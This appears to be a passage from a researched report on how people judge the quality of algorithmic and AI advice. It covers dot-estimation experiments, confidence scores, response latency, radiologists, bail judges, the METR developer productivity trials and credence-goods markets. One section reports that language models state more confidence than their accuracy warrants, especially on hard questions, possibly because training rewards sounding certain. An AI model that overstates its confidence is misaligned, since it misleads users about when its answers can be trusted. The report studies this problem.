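A pricing manager could make the same mistake. Suppose one algorithm's prices earn $100 more than another's in 99 cases out of 100, but $20,000 less in the remaining case. Following it costs her about $101 per decision on average. But after 50 decisions, about 60% of managers who followed it would not have seen the large loss. They would be $5,000 ahead, and their own experience would give them no reason to switch.

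## Judging advice by explanations and displayed signs of quality

An explanation of how an algorithm works could help users when outcomes are too rare or come too late to judge its advice by, because users may spot a flaw in the method before it causes a visible error. For example, a physician who learns that a diagnostic system's training data included only adults has reason to doubt its advice about children before it misdiagnoses one. Developers can also display signs of quality, such as an accuracy rate or a confidence score. Users may also treat how long the algorithm takes to answer, or how confident its wording is, as signs of quality.

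### What an explanation changed in the dot experiment

In the explanation arm of the dot experiment, 314 participants learned how the algorithm worked but never saw a correct answer. When they revised their estimates, three squares on the image marked where the algorithm had sampled, and they read that it counted the dots in these squares and predicted the total from them. Biermann and colleagues did not tell participants that the advice was too low, but they could see that the squares lay at the edges, where there were few dots.

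The table shows the average log distances of the revised estimates in all four arms.

| Arm | Participants | Distance to the advice | Distance to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 324 | 0.426 | 0.897 |
| Explanation | 314 | 0.842 | 1.258 |
| Outcome feedback | 312 | 0.711 | 0.479 |
| Both | 313 | 0.969 | 0.792 |

Participants given the explanation followed the advice less than those without any aid, but their estimates were worse. They were typically wrong by a factor of 3.5, compared with 2.5 in the no-aid group, and the difference is more than five times its standard error.

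The effect took a few rounds to appear. In the first two rounds, participants moved towards the advice after seeing it, and in the third they hardly moved. In every round from the fourth on, their average distance from the advice was greater after they saw it than before (0.78 versus 0.64 on average), although many of these differences were not individually significant.

Compared with the no-aid arm, the distance to the advice rose by 0.42 and the distance to the truth by 0.36, which suggests that much of the movement was in the wrong direction. The advice was below the truth, so participants who went moderately above it would have moved closer to the truth, as people with feedback did on average. Those who went below it would have moved away from both the advice and the truth.

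### Noticing a bias and correcting it

Biermann and colleagues conclude that recognising a bias and correcting it are separate skills. In their interpretation, participants understood from the explanation that the algorithm was biased but had no better estimate to replace its advice.

Suppose we simplify the first image by dividing it into 25 squares, 16 along the border and 9 inside. The algorithm's estimate of 600 is correct only if all 25 squares contain about 24 dots, like those along the border. A participant who sees that the inside squares are fuller knows that 600 is too low, but not whether the answer is 800 or 3,000. To correct the estimate, she also has to estimate how many dots an inside square contains. If it contains about 140, the total is 16 × 24 + 9 × 140 = 1,644. Participants could at least have treated the advice as a lower limit, but the researchers saw no evidence that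 they did.

In 2022, they also suggested that many participants were overconfident and rejected advice that was still better than their own judgment. The advice was more accurate than the average initial estimate in 13 of the 16 rounds in this arm. But the 2025 version reports that the explanation lowered participants' trust in the algorithm without raising their confidence in their own estimates, so they seem to have doubted it without thinking they could do better.

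Some participants may have been confused. Revised estimates of zero were much more common in the two arms with an explanation, and only these arms had a cluster of estimates between about 10 and 100. Such answers strongly affect the average. In the first round, an estimate of 50 is 3.5 from the truth on the log scale, almost four times the average distance in the no-aid arm.

When the researchers left out revised estimates below 100 (1,294 of 20,208 across the four arms), the harm from the explanation shrank considerably and was only just significant (p = 0.047). They had stated in 2022 that explanation hurts performance, but in 2025 they claim only that it does not improve performance and may hurt it.

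Biermann and colleagues could not establish why people gave such low answers. The number of zeros fell over the rounds, which fits people hoping to skip to an easier task better than people irritated by the explanation. Others may have thought they should count only the dots inside the three squares, but the low estimates clustered below that number. These estimates would fit the average count in a single square, although it seems odd that someone would read the explanation so carefully and still misunderstand the task.

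It isn't obvious that these answers should be left out. If the explanation caused them, removing them hides part of its harm, since a firm that explains an algorithm to all its staff will also have some who misunderstand. But the low answers weaken the claim that participants noticed the bias, because someone who types 50 by mistake also ends up far from the advice. Explanation still reduced adherence after the researchers left these answers out, so some participants probably did notice the bias.

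In the arm with both aids, the two effects on accuracy roughly cancelled, and accuracy did not differ significantly from the no-aid arm. The comparison with the feedback arm is more useful for an organisation that already shows its staff the outcomes. Adding the explanation to the feedback increased the typical error from a factor of 1.6 to 2.2.

### Explanations of individual recommendations

The dot explanation describes the algorithm's general method. A local explanation describes why an algorithm made a particular recommendation, for example by showing how much each fact about a patient contributed to it. In theory, this should help users decide case by case whether to follow the recommendation. If no single fact contributes much, they may realise that the recommendation is uncertain.

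In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested this idea by asking people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about the person, such as age and occupation, and a model's prediction. Some also saw a chart of how far each fact had pushed the prediction up or down. They relied on the model about as much when it was uncertain as when it was confident, as did participants without the chart. Only nine people saw the chart, so this is weak evidence that such explanations never help.

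In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, explanations increased both trust and accuracy. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that participants became more willing to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. The added trust improved accuracy only because the AI was right 87% of the time, while people on their own were right 51% of the time. If the AI had been less accurate than its users, the same increase in trust would have made their decisions worse.

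Studies disagree about whether explanations make people more confident. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), Alufaisan and colleagues found that help from an AI raised confidence slightly, and that adding an explanation did not raise it further. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered on their own, then saw the AI's answer, and then an explanation. They were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the answer and 48.8% after the explanation, but their confidence rose. The reported statistics suggest a sample of only about 27. If the result holds more widely, users may feel more confident and think they have checked the advice when they have only read an argument for it.

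### Stated accuracy

The simplest sign of quality is an accuracy rate, which is how often the algorithm is right. In 2019, Yin and colleagues studied how showing people this rate affects their trust. Zhang and colleagues report that people in several early experiments trusted a model more and followed it more often when they saw that it had a high accuracy rate.

People respond to an AI's stated accuracy, but not always enough. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. If it was equally accurate in the experiment, they could have scored about 76% by copying it, but they scored about 50%. The more confident they were in their own answer, the less likely they were to give it up when the AI disagreed.

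An accuracy rate also applies only to cases like those in the test. The income model was right 84% of the time on its test data but 75% of the time in the experiment, because the researchers had deliberately included more cases where its predictions were uncertain. A user who knew only the 84% figure would need about 116 outcomes to reliably detect that the model was less accurate on her cases (at the 5% level with 80% power).

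The developer usually chooses the test cases, so has a lot of control over the reported accuracy. If the developer of the dot algorithm tested it on images with evenly spread dots, he could honestly report that it was very accurate, but this would mislead a user whose images have crowded dots. An independent certifier could choose the cases instead, but users would still need to know whether those cases resemble their own.

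### Confidence scores

A confidence score is the algorithm's estimate of the probability that a particular answer is right. Unlike an overall accuracy rate, it can help the user identify which answers to doubt. Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested calibrated scores on 72 people recruited on Mechanical Turk. Participants practised on 20 cases and then made 40 income predictions, each time giving their own answer before choosing between it and the model's. Some were told how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. Every participant learned the correct answer after each case.

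Participants who weren't shown the model's confidence score relied on the model about equally at all levels of confidence. Even after seeing dozens of outcomes, they apparently had little idea which of its predictions were less reliable. Participants who were shown the score relied on the model much more when its confidence was above 80%. This is one of the clearest cases in which a displayed sign of quality helped people judge advice.

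But the score did not make their final decisions more accurate. The researchers think this is because people and the model found the same cases difficult. The invented example below uses the experiment's overall accuracy (75% for the model and 65% for people) and assumes 50 cases of each kind.

| | Model is confident | Model is unsure | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's correct answers | 45 | 30 | 75 |
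| Person's correct answers | 40 | 25 | 65 |
| Person follows the model only when it is confident | 45 | 25 | 70 |

A person who follows the model only when its confidence is high gets 70 answers right, fewer than if she always copied it. If she were instead right in 40 of the cases where its confidence is low, she would get 85. Knowing when to doubt advice helps only someone who has a better alternative, as in the dot experiment.

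The developer controls how the system calculates a confidence score and whether users see it. Zhang and colleagues checked that their scores were calibrated, but warn that many models' scores are not. An algorithm can also give a high score because it lacks the information that would reveal its error. Suppose the dot algorithm gave a high score whenever its three squares contained similar numbers of dots. Since all three squares lie near the edges, their counts could be similar even when the estimate is little more than a third of the true number.

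### Response time

In 2019, Park and colleagues reported that a slower algorithm improved users' assessments of its accuracy. A pause may give people time to think about their own answer before they see the advice, but they may also treat the pause as a sign of quality.

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt et al., 2026) found evidence of the second effect. In the study, 240 people completed three writing or advice tasks with GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. Its answers began to appear after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group. Participants who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited longer did. Many attributed the delay to deliberation, although some who waited a long time became frustrated or wondered whether the system was reliable.

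All groups used the same model, and the researchers' software delayed its answers, so the wait contained no information about quality. Outside the experiment, a longer wait sometimes does indicate a better answer, since some language models can spend longer on a question to answer it more accurately. But a user can't tell from the wait alone whether the model is working on her question, the server is busy, or a designer has added a delay. Tan and colleagues describe response time as something designers can adjust, with ethical implications.

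### How language models sound

The dot algorithm gave participants only a number. A language model usually adds reasons, in fluent, often confident prose, and users may judge the answer by how it reads. This works only if they find right answers more convincing than wrong ones.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can judge whether a language model's answers are right. Each of their 301 participants read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The questions were either multiple-choice questions on academic subjects or short trivia. The researchers also calculated the model's internal confidence, which participants did not see, from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

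To compare the two, we can use the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who always gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The table shows the results for the 122 participants who read the models' ordinary explanations.

| Model | Model's accuracy | AUC of the model's internal confidence | AUC of people's confidence |
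|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal probabilities contained much more information about which were right. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy. This is partly due to the design, because the researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, including many that were hard for the models. Participants who expected ordinary questions would have had reason to expect better answers.

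Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at judging which were correct. In a second experiment with 179 of the participants, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations. The long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Confidence was highest for the long explanations, but the AUC was 0.54 for those and 0.57 for the version without reasons, which is not a meaningful difference.

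A smaller study suggests that the effect of length may be more complicated. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge 15 GPT-5 answers to critical-thinking questions. The researchers had made seven of the answers wrong by changing the conclusion but leaving the reasoning intact. Participants recognised wrong answers about 25% of the time when they were short, 54% when they were of medium length, and 31% when they were long. The confidence intervals are wide, and the seven wrong answers were to different questions, so the medium ones may have contained more obvious mistakes. More strikingly, participants did worse than a coin toss on the short and long ones, even though they could have found the errors without outside knowledge by checking whether the conclusion followed from the reasoning.

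People respond sensibly to expressions of doubt. Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin some explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and participants' confidence rose in that order. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, participants' confidence was closer to the model's actual accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, and when they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

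The models in that study are old, but newer ones are also overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. The gap is larger on hard questions, because stated confidence falls less than accuracy does. For example, suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. A model would match the study's averages if it were 93% confident and 95% accurate on the easy ones, but 83% confident and 63% accurate on the hard ones. Users would then be misled most on the hard questions, where they are also least likely to know the answer.

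Developers influence this tone when they train models on people's ratings of answers. If people prefer answers that sound certain, the training rewards certainty whether or not the answers are right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* raises this possibility, and *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) also describes users' preference for certainty as a cause of overconfidence.

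Users can check an answer by asking the model how sure it is, but the way they ask seems to matter. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in answers presented as their own than in the same kind of answer presented as the user's, and that this confidence was a worse guide to accuracy. The paper therefore recommends putting the answer in the user's message before asking the model how likely the answer is to be right.

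## Whether professionals and regular users do better

Most participants in these experiments used an algorithm for a single session, on a task outside their own work, with small sums at stake. Professionals know their field, may use the same tool for years, and can harm a patient or lose a job by following bad advice. These differences could help them judge the advice, or at least give them more reason to try.

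### Expert knowledge without the answers

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients. About 60% of the radiologists had worked with AI tools before. For each patient, they estimated the probability of several conditions, such as an opacity in the lungs, and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. Depending on the case, they also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history (including the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results), both, or neither.

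These radiologists knew more about the AI than most users do. The researchers told them how accurate it was, how it compared with other radiologists, and that it used only the X-ray. The radiologists also saw its output for fifty example patients. But the paper describes no feedback on individual cases, and radiologists often lack such feedback in practice too. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, and where one exists, whether the patient gets it depends on the radiologist's recommendation. The researchers also lacked definitive results, so they measured accuracy against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

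By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' own predictions 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their average accuracy. Their accuracy rose when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and fell when its prediction was uncertain. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their average error by 4%.

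The radiologists could have benefited from the AI, since an ideal combination of its predictions and theirs would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the missed benefit to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgment, and they treated its prediction as independent of theirs, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

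Suppose half of all patients have a condition, and a radiologist and the AI both estimate a 70% probability from the same shadow. The AI's prediction adds no information, so the radiologist should stay at 70%. If she treats it as independent, she multiplies the odds (7/3 × 7/3) and arrives at 84%. If she also gives it only half the weight an independent prediction would deserve, she arrives at 78%, so the second mistake partly offsets the first. But when the AI's prediction reflects something she missed, giving it too little weight only makes her less accurate.

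The radiologists thought fairly well of the AI. In a final survey, 16% considered it inaccurate and 13% considered it unlikely to help in clinical practice. Of the 104 who commented on it, 57 called it helpful, according to a language model that sorted the comments. They were about right about its accuracy, though they may just have remembered the figures they had read at the start. They seem to have overrated its helpfulness, since on average it had not helped them. This comparison is loose because the survey asked about clinical practice, not the cases they had just read. Still, people seem able to know how accurate an algorithm is overall without knowing when to follow it.

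The researchers offered a random subset of the radiologists a chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy, but this did not significantly change the effects of the AI. The bonus is modest for a doctor, and much less than what is at stake with a real patient.

The experiment also did not last long enough to show what radiologists learn over years of use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system as it introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. In more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists agreed with the AI 84% of the time when it flagged a clot and 97% when it did not. They rejected 30% of the flags at first and 12% by the second year.

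The radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have got used to accepting them. The rejection rate alone can't distinguish these explanations. Suppose 88 of 100 flags are right. A radiologist who rejects only the 12 wrong ones makes no mistakes, while one who rejects 12 at random makes about 21, yet both have a rejection rate of 12%. Patient mortality did not change after the AI was introduced, which is somewhat reassuring, but mortality depends on much more than how a radiologist reads one scan.

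Even with this much experience, the radiologists disagreed about the AI. Some rejected half of its flags, while others accepted nearly all. They could all be right only if their patients or their own abilities differed greatly.

### When experts overrule an algorithm

A better test is whether people improve on the algorithm when they overrule it. If they can tell which recommendations are bad, the decisions they make instead should turn out better.

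Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, evaluated a pilot in a city inspections department that used two algorithms to decide which restaurants to inspect. The simpler one ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations, and the more sophisticated one used more data. Both predicted violations considerably better than the inspectors did. Inspectors were free to overrule the recommendations, but their decisions were no better when they did.

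Inspectors may have had good reasons to overrule the algorithms that were unrelated to accuracy. For example, an inspector might believe the algorithm and still choose a restaurant that nobody has visited for two years. The published version of the study, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024), reports that inspectors overruled the algorithms partly to pursue other objectives of the department, but that this did not improve outcomes. The study measures what inspectors did with the advice and how well it worked, so it does not show what they thought of the algorithms.

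An inspector sees the violations at every restaurant she visits, often within hours of choosing it. Most radiologists get feedback much more slowly. But the inspector doesn't find out what she would have seen at the recommended restaurants she skips.

Bail judges cannot see how the defendants they jail would have behaved if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* compares judges' decisions with an algorithm's, using statistical methods designed for such partly hidden outcomes. When judges overruled the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have, and their overrides were mostly no better than random choices. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

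The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm when they overruled it are evidence that some experts can tell good recommendations from bad ones. A few judges would probably beat it by luck, so the estimated share with real skill depends on how well the analysis separates skill from luck. To beat the algorithm consistently when she disagrees with it, a judge has to have information it lacks or make better use of the information they share. For example, she might learn something relevant from a defendant's behaviour in court. But every judge can observe the defendant, and most of them did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. So a judge with extra information also has to know how much weight to give it compared with what the algorithm already uses.

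She can do this without any view of how accurate the algorithm is in general, like the shop manager who knows about a street festival. This knowledge is useful, but it is about the case rather than the algorithm.

### Estimating how much time a tool saves

Researchers rarely ask professionals how much a tool helped them and then compare the answer with a measurement. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that did both, run by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The trial included 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Most used the code editor Cursor with language models from Anthropic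 that were among the best available in early 2025.

The table shows how people expected AI to change the time a task took, and how it did.

| | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

After using AI on about eight tasks each, the developers gave an estimate of its effect on their speed that was only 4 percentage points from their forecast, while the measured effect was 43 points from it. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the tools may have made little difference to their speed. But even if the true slowdown was 2%, the developers overestimated the tools' effect by 22 points. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that they misjudged how AI affected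 their speed than that AI slowed them down.

The participants recorded how long they spent on each task and predicted these times fairly well. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. But they could not observe how long a task done with AI would have taken without it, or the reverse.

A developer could compare her average times with and without AI, but tasks vary so much in length that she would need a long time to detect a difference. If one standard deviation in task length corresponds to a factor of two, she would need about 250 tasks with AI and 250 without to detect a 19% slowdown reliably (at the 5% level with 80% power). At two hours per task, the average in the trial, that is about half a year of full-time work. The researchers needed fewer tasks because they pooled those of all the developers and adjusted for how difficult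 each one seemed beforehand.

The time a tool saves is different from the accuracy of its advice, but the developers are in a similar position to the driver with the broken cooler, who cannot tell whether a cheaper repair would have worked.

The same developers seem to have been much better at judging individual suggestions. They accepted less than 44% of the code Cursor generated. Three quarters said they read every line of it, and more than half said they often had to make major changes. They could also run the code to see whether it worked, and they knew things about their projects that nobody had written down. One developer said the AI did not account for a particular line that had to stay for compatibility with older versions. The trial did not check whether they rejected the right suggestions, but the finished code was of similar quality with and without AI, so they probably caught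 most of the bad ones.

It is less clear why they misjudged the time. When they could use AI, they spent less time writing code and searching for information, and more time writing prompts, checking the results, waiting, or doing nothing. Some said that working with AI took less effort. If people judge time partly by effort, an easier hour may seem shorter, but this is speculation. Nate Rush, who co-authored the trial's paper, said that their work does not fully explain the gap, as Davison reports in *Does AI really make coding faster?*

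Becker and colleagues found that developers did not clearly get faster over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, and that it slowed those who had used it before the trial about as much as those who had not. They did not test whether developers with more practice estimated their time savings better.

### Newer tools and heavier use

The slowdown of early 2025 is no longer a good guide to how AI affects programmers' speed. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less time (confidence interval 15% less to 9% more).

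The researchers consider these figures unreliable and think the true savings were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they did not want to do them without AI. Others declined to take part. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks and people that AI helps most. The researchers had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged people from taking part.

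If the returning developers still thought that AI saved them 20% of their time, they would now be about right. But this would not mean that they had learned to judge the time saved, because the same estimate was wrong by 39 points a few months earlier. The second experiment does not show whether developers' estimates change when the tool gets better or worse.

Regular use can make a tool harder to judge. For example, a developer who refuses to work without AI no longer finds out how long her tasks would take without it. As the tools improve, fewer people will be willing to make the comparison that would show how much they gain.

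Without such a comparison, researchers have to rely on what users say. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics, in early 2026. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much more valuable it made their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks that would otherwise not be worth doing, such as making an attractive dashboard for data they could have read in a spreadsheet.

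Some evidence suggests that these answers are too high. Seven respondents put the increase in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could find public results of the work for two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have been more careful because they knew about the developer trial, or AI may help less with their work. The sample was not representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

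People who build these systems also give very large estimates. Employees of Anthropic thought that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR estimated that, over the same year, the company's models improved 1.9 times as fast as before on a set of benchmarks. These figures measure different things, so we can't conclude that the employees were wrong by a factor of six. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR regarded the answers as very weak evidence, partly because the employees had put little effort into them.

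Gains are easier to measure when everyone does the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a piece of software run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with the older Opus 4.6 got in eight. Everyone in the pilot used AI, so it compares the two models but doesn't measure how much either helps compared with working without AI.

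A user's own hours may also be the wrong thing to measure, because AI can create extra work for other people. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed 300 million work events at 718 firms. AI made programmers more productive at coding, but the amount of software the firms produced did not rise as much. When programmers used AI agents, which carry out longer pieces of work on their own, their colleagues took longer to review code and sent more of it back for changes. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites similar data on 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted, but review times and bugs per developer grew several times faster than those gains.

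A programmer who says AI has doubled her speed may be right about her own work and still overestimate her team's gain. She sees that she finishes her code sooner, but she may not see how long a colleague spends reviewing it.

### Outcomes, skill and private information

The table compares the main cases on three features that could help users judge advice. Developers appear twice because judging a suggestion posed different problems from judging the time saved.

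| Users and what they had to judge | Access to outcomes | Skill relative to the tool | Private information | How well they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists: the AI's predictions | None described in the experiment | AI more accurate than 78% of them | Clinical history, in some cases | No more accurate on average with AI |
| Inspectors: which restaurants to visit | Only for restaurants they visited | Worse at predicting violations | Local knowledge and other objectives | Overrides did not improve decisions |
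| Bail judges: release recommendations | Only for defendants they released | Most did worse when they disagreed | What they learned in court | 90% did worse than the algorithm, 10% better |
| Developers: suggested code | Could run and test it | Experts on their own projects | Unwritten knowledge of the code | Rejected more than half, with no obvious loss of quality |
| Developers: time saved | Own times, but not the time without AI | Experts on their own projects | Unwritten knowledge of the code | Overestimated savings by 39 points |

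The two rows on developers are the most informative comparison because they cover the same people, tools and projects. Skill and private information therefore cannot explain why the developers judged suggested code well but time saved badly. The most obvious difference is that developers can test a suggestion within minutes but never see how long the task would have taken without AI. The evidence on suggested code is less direct than the evidence on time, so the contrast may be smaller than it looks.

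Skill helps people spot bad advice but reduces what they gain from good advice. In the 2025 trial, AI seemed to slow developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best. Most of the radiologists, by contrast, were less accurate than the AI, which made it hard for them to notice when it was wrong.

Private information is most useful when the user knows that the tool lacks it. The developer who knew why a line of code had to stay could be fairly confident in rejecting a suggestion to delete it. The radiologists knew that the AI had not been given the clinical history, but they could not easily tell how much of what they saw in the X-ray was already reflected in the AI's advice.

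A firm could collect the comparison data that its individual developers lack. If 50 developers each did ten tasks and flipped a coin to decide whether to use AI on each one, the firm would have the 500 tasks it needs to detect a 19% difference. The developers would have to agree to do about half the tasks without AI.

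## What unverifiable quality does to buyers and sellers of advice

A firm must decide whether to buy an algorithm, and later whether to renew the contract, even if nobody there can tell how good its advice is. Economists have studied a similar problem in markets for repairs and medical treatment, where the seller usually knows much more than the customer.

### How an informed seller can cheat

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three ways a mechanic can cheat a customer. He can do a minor repair when the car needs a major one (undertreatment), do a major repair when a minor one would be enough (overtreatment), or do a minor repair and charge for a major one (overcharging). In their original 1973 paper, Darby and Karni considered unnecessary repairs by mechanics with spare time and false bills from mechanics with more customers than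 they could serve.

Under liability, the mechanic has to provide a repair that solves the problem. Under verifiability, the customer can see which repair she got, for example by asking for the replaced part, so he can charge only for the repair he did.

The example below uses numbers from the experiment by Dulleck and colleagues. A working car is worth 10 points to its owner, and half of all cars need a major repair. A minor repair costs the mechanic 2 points and a major one 6. He charges 6 points for a minor repair and 8 for a major one, the prices that sellers in the experiment chose most often. If the customer stays away, she and the mechanic get 1.6 points each.

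| Car needs | Mechanic does | Mechanic charges for | Mechanic's profit | Customer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major repair | Major | Major | 2 | 2 |
| Major repair | Minor | Minor | 4 | −6 |
| Major repair | Minor | Major | 6 | −8 |
| Minor repair | Minor | Minor | 4 | 4 |
| Minor repair | Minor | Major | 6 | 2 |
| Minor repair | Major | Major | 2 | 2 |

Without either rule, the mechanic earns most by always doing the minor repair and charging for the major one. The customer then loses 3 points on average. If she foresees this, she will pay at most 3 points for a repair, which leaves the mechanic a profit of 1 point. He would rather not trade for that, so the market collapses.

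Liability rules out undertreatment. Overtreatment disappears too, because the mechanic earns more by billing for extra work without doing it. He still overcharges customers who need a minor repair, but every car works, every customer gains 2 points, and he earns 4 on average.

Verifiability rules out overcharging, but at these prices it doesn't help the customer. The mechanic earns 4 points from a minor repair and 2 from a major one, so he does the minor repair on every car. The customer loses 1 point on average. If he charged 6 for a minor repair and 10 for a major one, he would earn 4 either way and have no reason to choose the wrong repair. The customer would gain 2 points on average, enough to bring her to the garage. In theory, mechanics should choose such prices, and verifiability should work as well as liability. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that this result also requires customers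 to be alike, and a second diagnosis to cost so much that the customer stays with the first mechanic.

### The laboratory test

Dulleck and colleagues tested the theory with 936 students, who played buyers and sellers for 16 rounds. The table shows the results for buyers who met a random seller in each round and could not recognise sellers from earlier rounds.

| | Neither rule | Liability | Verifiability | Both rules |
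|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who traded | 45% | 82% | 50% | 82% |
| Share of the possible gains from trade | 18% | 84% | 16% | 81% |
| Undertreatment of buyers with a major problem | 53% | Impossible | 60% | Impossible |
| Overcharging of buyers with a minor problem | 88% | 75% | Impossible | Impossible |
| Buyer's average profit | 1.00 | 2.12 | 1.06 | 2.37 |

Liability worked about as well as the theory predicts, while verifiability made almost no difference. Without liability, buyers would have earned more by never trading. Verifiability failed partly because about 95% of the prices gave sellers a higher margin on the minor treatment. Even when the margins were equal, sellers gave the major treatment in 40% of the cases where the minor one was enough. One possible reason is that sellers dislike earning less than the buyer. At prices of 4 and 8, the seller earns 2 points either way, but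 a buyer who needs only the minor treatment gains 6 from it and 2 from the major one.

The theory was also too pessimistic about sellers. With neither rule in force, 27% of them gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds.

In other versions of the experiment, buyers could recognise sellers they had met before. When neither rule applied, this led buyers to trust sellers more, and trade rose from 45% to 63%. Overcharging fell, but undertreatment did not (56%, compared with 53% when buyers could not recognise sellers). Competition between sellers reduced prices by about two points and increased trade, but did not clearly make sellers more honest.

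Reputation had a much larger effect in earlier experiments on experience goods by Huck, Lünser and Tyran. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that this is because buyers in those experiments always discovered when a seller had cheated them. In their own experiment, a buyer with a minor problem could not find out that the same seller would have undertreated a major one.

### What carries over to algorithmic advice

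Overcharging has a close equivalent in algorithmic advice. A developer could charge for his best model and run a cheaper one. The customer might be able to verify from usage records which model she got, but she still would not know how accurate its advice was in her business. Overtreatment matters less because more accurate advice is generally worth more, although a firm can still pay more for extra accuracy than it gains.

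The equivalent of undertreatment is a poorly tested algorithm. Suppose one developer spends 60 a year per customer on a forecasting tool that is worth 100 a year to a shop, and another spends 20 on a tool that is worth 40. Both charge 90 a year. If shops can judge the tools after a year, the first developer earns 30 every year, while the second earns 70 once and loses the customer. By the end of the third year, the first developer has earned more. But if the tool is like a label credence good, shops can't learn its quality by using it, and the second developer earns 70 every year. Shops that foresee this will pay no more than 40, and at that price no developer can afford to make the better tool.

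The example assumes that each developer knows how good his tool is. Biermann and colleagues leave open whether developers know this, and a developer who has tested his tool only in city-centre shops may not know how well it works in a village. Punishing false claims won't help if he believes what he says. A promise to refund the fee can still help, because a poor result costs him money whether or not he expected it. This gives him a reason to test the tool in villages before selling it there.

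The person who uses an algorithm often isn't the one who pays for it. Dulleck and colleagues note that patients with insurance worry less about unnecessary treatment because they don't pay its full cost. In a chain of shops, head office may pay for the tool and ask managers whether to renew the contract, but the managers' satisfaction is poor evidence of the tool's value. The software developers in METR's trial thought that AI had saved them time when it had apparently slowed them down, and they would presumably have recommended renewal. Head office could learn more by comparing the tool's forecasts with the actual customer numbers at all its shops, if somebody keeps both.

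### What people pay for advice

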